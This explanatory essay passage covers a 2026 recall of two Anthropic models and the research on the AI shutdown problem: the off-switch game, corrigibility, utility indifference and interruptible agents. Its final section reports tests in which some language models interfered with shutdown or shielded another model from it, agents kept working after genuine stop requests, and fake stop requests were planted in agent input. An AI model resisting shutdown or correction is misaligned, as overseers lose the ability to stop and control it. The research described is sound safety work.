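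The models probably never stopped running altogether. During the suspension, Anthropic developed a new safeguard for Fable 5 and measured how well it worked, and government researchers tested the safeguards too, all of which would have been very difficult without running the model. Customers lost access, but the weights remained intact, and Anthropic could restore the service as soon as the government allowed it.

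This is strong evidence that a provider can cut customers off from a hosted model in an evening. Customers lost access a little over four and a half hours after the letter, which is fast enough for a danger that builds up over days but too slow for an attack that needs only minutes. By then the public had already been using Fable 5 for three days.

The recall also depended on Anthropic's willingness to obey. The company resisted informal requests and gave in only to a legal order that it considered mistaken and that had a doubtful legal basis. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring such use under export law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". A company could have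 challenged the order in court to keep its model running, or ignored it if it was outside the reach of American law.

Anthropic cut off live input, in the sense that customers' questions no longer reached the models. It could do this only because it and its partners controlled the computers. If the public had been able to download Fable 5 on June 9, the same letter could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic, but not the use of existing copies. The recall did not test control through training data, since nobody withheld or deleted any. It also did not test whether a provider could stop a model that resisted shutdown, since neither model is reported to have done so.

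### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The Amazon researchers had asked Fable 5 questions that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could write equivalent code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that defenders would normally ask such questions.

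One source familiar with the government's thinking disagreed, complaining to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and saying the company could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access when officials first raised it. Outsiders had little basis for judging between the two accounts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

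If Anthropic was right about the other models, the recall did little to keep this ability from attackers. They could have switched to a rival's model the same night, and an order to Anthropic did not bind Moonshot. A recall protects people best when no other available model can do what the recalled one can. Mythos 5 may have been such a model, since Anthropic considered it better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. But a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order, and Anthropic maintains that the flaw exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities.

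After two weeks, on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable 5 remained off.

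This order of return makes more sense as a judgment about users than about the models, since Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government was prepared to trust a known group of organizations with Mythos 5 before it trusted the public with Fable 5.

The government lifted its controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on July 1, nearly 19 days after the shutdown. Customers of the big cloud services waited a little longer. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the government for repeatedly changing its position.

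Anthropic brought Fable 5 back without having to retrain it from scratch. Instead, the company trained a new classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials could test them before release.

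A provider can make such a change for every customer at once, without asking them to install anything. Hosting therefore gives a provider less drastic options than a shutdown. In this case, a repair to the safeguards eventually satisfied the government.

### The cost to customers

Customers had no time to prepare. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so they would have lost access to Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. In its complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". A company seeking a court order has good reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Still,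 a small company could suffer if it had rebuilt its work around a model that suddenly became unavailable.

The greater harm may have been to people trying to prevent attacks. More than a hundred executives and security specialists, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government within two days of the shutdown. They complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses, and had only limited time to do so before attackers had similar tools.

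The National Security Agency pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Parts of the agency then lost access to Mythos 5, which they had been using, GovCon Wire reports.

No one knows how much security work the shutdown delayed, and no one has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed because of it. Anthropic's other models kept working, which limited the harm. Most customers could return to Opus 4.8, which had been among the company's best models until a few days earlier. A hospital or power company that depended on Fable 5 and had no older model ready to take over would have been in much greater danger.

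Some of the problems continued after July 1. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier blocks more harmless requests than before, especially during ordinary programming. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users complained that the restored model handled fewer coding tasks and refused basic questions about biology.

Other developers were also affected. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would initially release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. The administration had requested this without issuing a public order like the one Anthropic had received. One person told Axios that the government had in effect created a licensing system, because companies would not risk a confrontation with the White House.

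Governments and companies that saw Fable 5 disappear may now want models that nobody else can switch off. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* predicts that countries that lose access to American models will develop their own or look for less restrictive suppliers. Gloster warned that broad restrictions could push users toward "less transparent channels". An open-weight model on a company's own servers would have kept working through the night of June 12 because no outsider could have switched it off. This makes such models attractive to ordinary businesses, but it also makes them impossible to recall.

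## Whether a capable system would allow itself to be switched off

Nobody has reported that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 resisted the June 2026 recall, but a more capable system with tools and a long task to finish might behave differently. Some researchers think that almost any goal gives such a system a reason to avoid shutdown, and their argument applies equally to cutting off its data.

### Why almost any goal favors staying on

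*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry back to Alan Turing, who in 1951 imagined people controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro pointed out in 2008 that a machine needs only a goal it can't achieve while it is off, not a survival instinct, to resist shutdown. His point answers those who have argued that switching a machine off should be easy because it won't protect itself unless somebody programs it to.

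Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose the robot succeeds with probability p if it stays on, and someone switches it off first with probability d. Its chance of success is

(1 − d) × p

If a robot that cares only about fetching coffee has a 90 percent chance of succeeding when left on, and a 10 percent chance of being switched off first, its overall chance of success is 81 percent. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90 percent, so the robot has a reason to disable it. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer quotes Russell's view that the same holds for "more or less any definite objective", including curing cancer.

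The calculation for data is almost identical. Suppose a system succeeds with probability p if it has its data and q if it doesn't, and someone cuts the data with probability c. Protecting the data raises its chance of success by

c × (p − q)

Cutting off data would stop a system that can't work without it, but such a system also has the strongest reason to prevent the cut. A system that does just as well without the data gains nothing by protecting the supply, but cutting the supply won't stop it. Even when the control is a chip that halts without a license, a planning system has a reason to make sure the license arrives.

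*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) extends the argument to changes in a system's goals. A system will usually achieve less of its current goal if someone replaces that goal with a different one, so it has a reason to resist retraining or unlearning that would change its goal.

This argument assumes a system that plans toward a goal and understands that someone might interfere. A recommender ranks the items it is given and makes no plans to stay on. Language models are harder to classify. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth acknowledges that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for choosing the best action. But AI agents built on language models pursue goals over many steps, so the argument may apply better to them than to a chatbot that answers one question.

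A system may also have more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent might care about people's wishes as well as its task, and that this concern could outweigh the benefit of staying on. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an agent that believed it was about to cause one might have good reason to stop. The coffee example shows that staying on helps with a single goal, but not what an agent with several goals would do.

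Other researchers have tried to show that resistance is likely by counting possible goals. In a simplified version, switching off leads to one outcome and staying on leads to any of n others. If a system is equally likely to value each outcome most, the chance that it prefers to be off is

1 / (n + 1)

If a system is equally likely to choose any of its options, and it has 99 alternatives to being switched off, the chance that it chooses to be switched off is 1 percent. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, because training also influences how a system acts in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that a fact about most possible goals is little help in predicting how one particular agent will behave.

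These objections weaken the prediction that a typical system will resist being switched off, but a system that has an unfinished task and gives little weight to anything else still has a reason to resist.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a kind of robot that would have no reason to resist. Their robot tries to give a person what that person wants, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be positive or negative. It has three options:

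1. It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. It can propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U], the average value of the action given what it believes, and 0. If it waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The two options are worth

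not waiting: max(E[U], 0)

waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worth less than the alternatives. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both U's average and 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

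0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If the robot waits, the person blocks the action in the bad case, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot gains 2 by leaving its off switch alone, even though it is 90 percent sure that the action is good.

The robot gains by waiting for the person's decision about the switch because that decision reveals information the robot lacks. Lightning could also turn the robot off, but it would strike whether the robot's action was good or bad, so the robot would have good reason to install a lightning rod. Similarly, a robot that sees the person's interruptions as random has no reason to wait.

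Silently cutting off data is a poor way to stop even a well-designed robot, because the robot may not be able to tell a human decision from a broken cable. A cut gives the robot evidence that something may be wrong with its plan only if the robot recognizes the cut as a human decision.

People make mistakes, however. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice one time in five, the robot gets to carry out a good action only 80 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth

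0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8

which is less than the 7 it expects from acting at once, so the robot no longer waits. To find where it changes its choice, let A be the probability of the good outcome times its value, and B the probability of the bad outcome times its cost. When A is larger than B, the robot waits only if the person's error rate is below

B / (A + B)

Here A is 9 and B is 2, so the limit is 2/11, or about 18 percent. It falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

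| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

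Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting pays when the robot is very unsure and the person's choices closely follow what is good for them.

Their example of when waiting would be wrong is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can choose the right action, but the toddler doesn't know when to press the off button. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result that an agent that works out what people really want can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders, though it sometimes disobeys them.

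Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfect human will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The table shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

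The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from their decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. This is a serious limitation, because modern language models are trained on a vast amount of text about what people want.

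Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would solve the problem. They imagine programmers who tell a system to maximize people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining if it does something alarming. The system might be unsure which drugs satisfy people most and study the question carefully. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty would not extend to the goal itself.

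### Why deference is not guaranteed

Neth gives two reasons why a robot might not wait even if its designers followed the advice of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. One is that the robot might not value information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average for an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But designers may prefer a more cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent can reasonably avoid information that might mislead it.

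An agent's certainty that it will update correctly is also hard to justify. Exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation in many realistic problems, so a real machine will at best approximate it. An agent that recognizes this may sometimes expect to do better without the information.

Neth's other reason is that the person's answer may not reflect what the person wants. People lie, deceive themselves and get misheard. In one of Neth's examples, a digital assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the value of the booking to Alice could be anything between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. The booking is good with probability 0.9, and is then worth 45 on average. In the bad case it is worth −5. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

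0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent, and Rob then books without asking.

The robot could also ask the person and learn from the answer without obeying it. In the earlier example, where the person errs one time in five, a refusal lowers the robot's confidence that the action is good from 90 to 69 percent. The action's average value is still positive, at about 0.8, so the robot would prefer to go ahead despite the refusal.

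Neth thinks this defeats the purpose of the off-switch game. Programmers were supposed to be able to leave a robot's goal partly open because they could always switch the robot off. If the robot defers only when its initial beliefs are sensible, the programmers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be as hard as getting the goal right.

Neth's argument refutes the claim that a system is guaranteed to defer, but doesn't show that systems would often refuse. A robot will also tolerate more human error if it thinks a mistake could be very bad. If the bad outcome in the last row of the table were worth −5,000 instead of −20, the robot would wait for the decision of a person who erred as much as a third of the time. Thorstad adds that an urgent request to stop is evidence of a possible catastrophe, and should make many agents more willing to shut down.

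This helps only if the robot's estimate of the danger is roughly right. A robot that wrongly considers a disaster impossible will treat the request to switch off as a mistake. Neth gives the example of a machine confident in a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange. Even if such cases were rare, a single one could do irreversible harm.

### Designing systems to accept shutdown

Other researchers have tried to make accepting shutdown part of a system's goals. Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button. It should stop when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, ensure that any new agents it builds also obey, and otherwise do its job. An obvious design gives the agent its normal goal until someone presses the button, then rewards it for shutting down. They prove that a badly chosen reward gives the agent an incentive either to prevent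 the press or to cause it.

Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal work, and someone will press the button with probability 50 percent. By manipulating people it can change that probability to 10 or 90 percent. Doing so costs it one point of normal work, which it loses only if nobody presses. Its expected scores are:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
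|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

If the agent gets a reward of 4 when the shutdown button is pressed, it tries to keep people from pressing it. If the reward is 16, it tries to get them to press it, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. It leaves the button alone when the reward is close to the value of its normal work, in this example between 7.75 and 10.25. The less the agent loses by manipulating people, the narrower this range becomes, so the safest choice is to make shutdown and normal work worth exactly the same to it. This approach is called utility indifference.

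The main weakness of making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button is that the agent then has no reason to keep the button working. The designers must also keep the values the agent assigns to the two outcomes equal as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open". They also reject the simpler idea of penalizing manipulation, because it would still leave a capable agent with a reason to look for manipulation that the penalty didn't cover.

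In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that learn by trial and error and so might learn to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a larger reward for bringing in boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

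Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how good action a is in situation s, and updates it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next situation, α sets the speed of learning and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The estimate uses the best action a′ available in the next situation, even if a person takes over and makes the agent do something else. Interruptions therefore don't teach the agent that a situation is bad. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so an agent trained with it can learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this, and that even an idealized agent able to learn any predictable environment can be made safely interruptible.

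The guarantee holds only in the long run, after the agent has explored its surroundings repeatedly. Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether it extends to policy search, the family of methods that includes much of the trial-and-error training of today's language models. *The Veto Variable* stresses that the result covers only agents that use particular learning rules. An agent that has read about off switches could reason about them without ever having been interrupted.

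In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. As Thorstad explains one of the theorems, an agent will try to stay on or to be shut down depending on which expected outcome it prefers.

Thornley's solution is an agent with incomplete preferences, which has no preference between some pairs of outcomes but doesn't find them equally good either. Someone who finds two jobs equally good would take whichever one added a dollar to the salary, but someone with no preference between two very different careers might still have none after the raise. Thornley's agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers doing more work in an hour to doing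 less, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to run longer.

Thorstad describes how Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents this way. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could make the game last longer by moving onto a certain square. The researchers scored how evenly each agent chose among the possible lengths:

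Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, the score is highest, at 1, when the agent chooses each half the time. The agents learned to choose lengths almost at random, and still collected nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had.

Thorstad objects that agents that are neutral about how long they run give up too much. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that picks each half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, while one that always picks the long game collects 100. The neutral agent still gets the maximum score because Cullen and colleagues compare it only with the best possible result for each length, though they recognize that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. A defender could reply that people who want an off switch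 don't want a machine to extend its own running time, however many coins it would collect. But a machine that ignores how long it will last may also neglect ordinary maintenance.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game. The person tells the robot what to do and whether to shut down, and the robot's preferences about its task and about shutdown must not depend on each other. This separates the two in theory, but designers would still have to train a real system to keep them independent.

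Conitzer considers the opposite of Russell's coffee robot, an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. It would do useful work only because it couldn't reach the switch, or because people had promised to switch it off afterward. If it became more powerful than expected, it would use its new abilities to turn itself off. Conitzer doesn't present this as a finished solution. The AI might do great damage to make sure it stayed off, and a company that found its product switching itself off would be tempted to make the switch harder to reach.

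### What tests have found

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models interfere with shutdown, at least in artificial settings. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered even when explicitly told not to, in one case 97 percent of the time. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study by University of California researchers in which all seven models tested acted to keep another model from being shut down.

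Researchers disagree about the cause. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that the models were confused because they had a task to finish and a warning that they would soon be shut down, but no clear instruction about which took priority. When the team stated that shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs each. The models complied even when they learned that a newer model would replace them, and when the shutdown came after they had finished their work.

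Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions reduced interference with shutdown but didn't always eliminate it. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of trials under their strongest wording. Google DeepMind tried the group's wording and found it less effective than its own, which suggests that small differences in phrasing have a large effect. The company doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but thinks this test is too sensitive to wording to detect one.

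A critic in the online discussion replied that the results are just what Omohundro's argument predicts, because the models inferred that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. The critic doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a more capable system might find. A defender of the study answered that a tendency to finish one assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency to stay on, and that the tests give no evidence of the general tendency.

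The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Russell's robot has no survival instinct either, and would have no reason to resist being switched off once it had delivered the coffee. In the tests, too, resistance appeared when a task was unfinished and disappeared when it was done. The tests are much weaker evidence of how a system would behave in a dangerous emergency. Thorstad notes that no model in Schlatter's experiments was about to cause serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4.

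*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on software tasks and let each model check whether a shutdown request really came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0 to 11.7 percent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent, while the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, often explaining that the task came first or was nearly done. Others said the request looked suspicious. These explanations may not be the real reasons the models failed to comply. The tests also didn't examine whether a model would try to prevent its operator from making a shutdown request.

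An agent can reasonably be suspicious of a message telling it to stop, because anyone might have sent it. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking whether such requests were genuine, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0 to 23 percent, and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5 percent. They also hid unauthorized stop requests in the data the agents were reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none. If an agent readily obeys stop requests but can't check who sent them, an attacker may be able to stop it as easily as its operator can.
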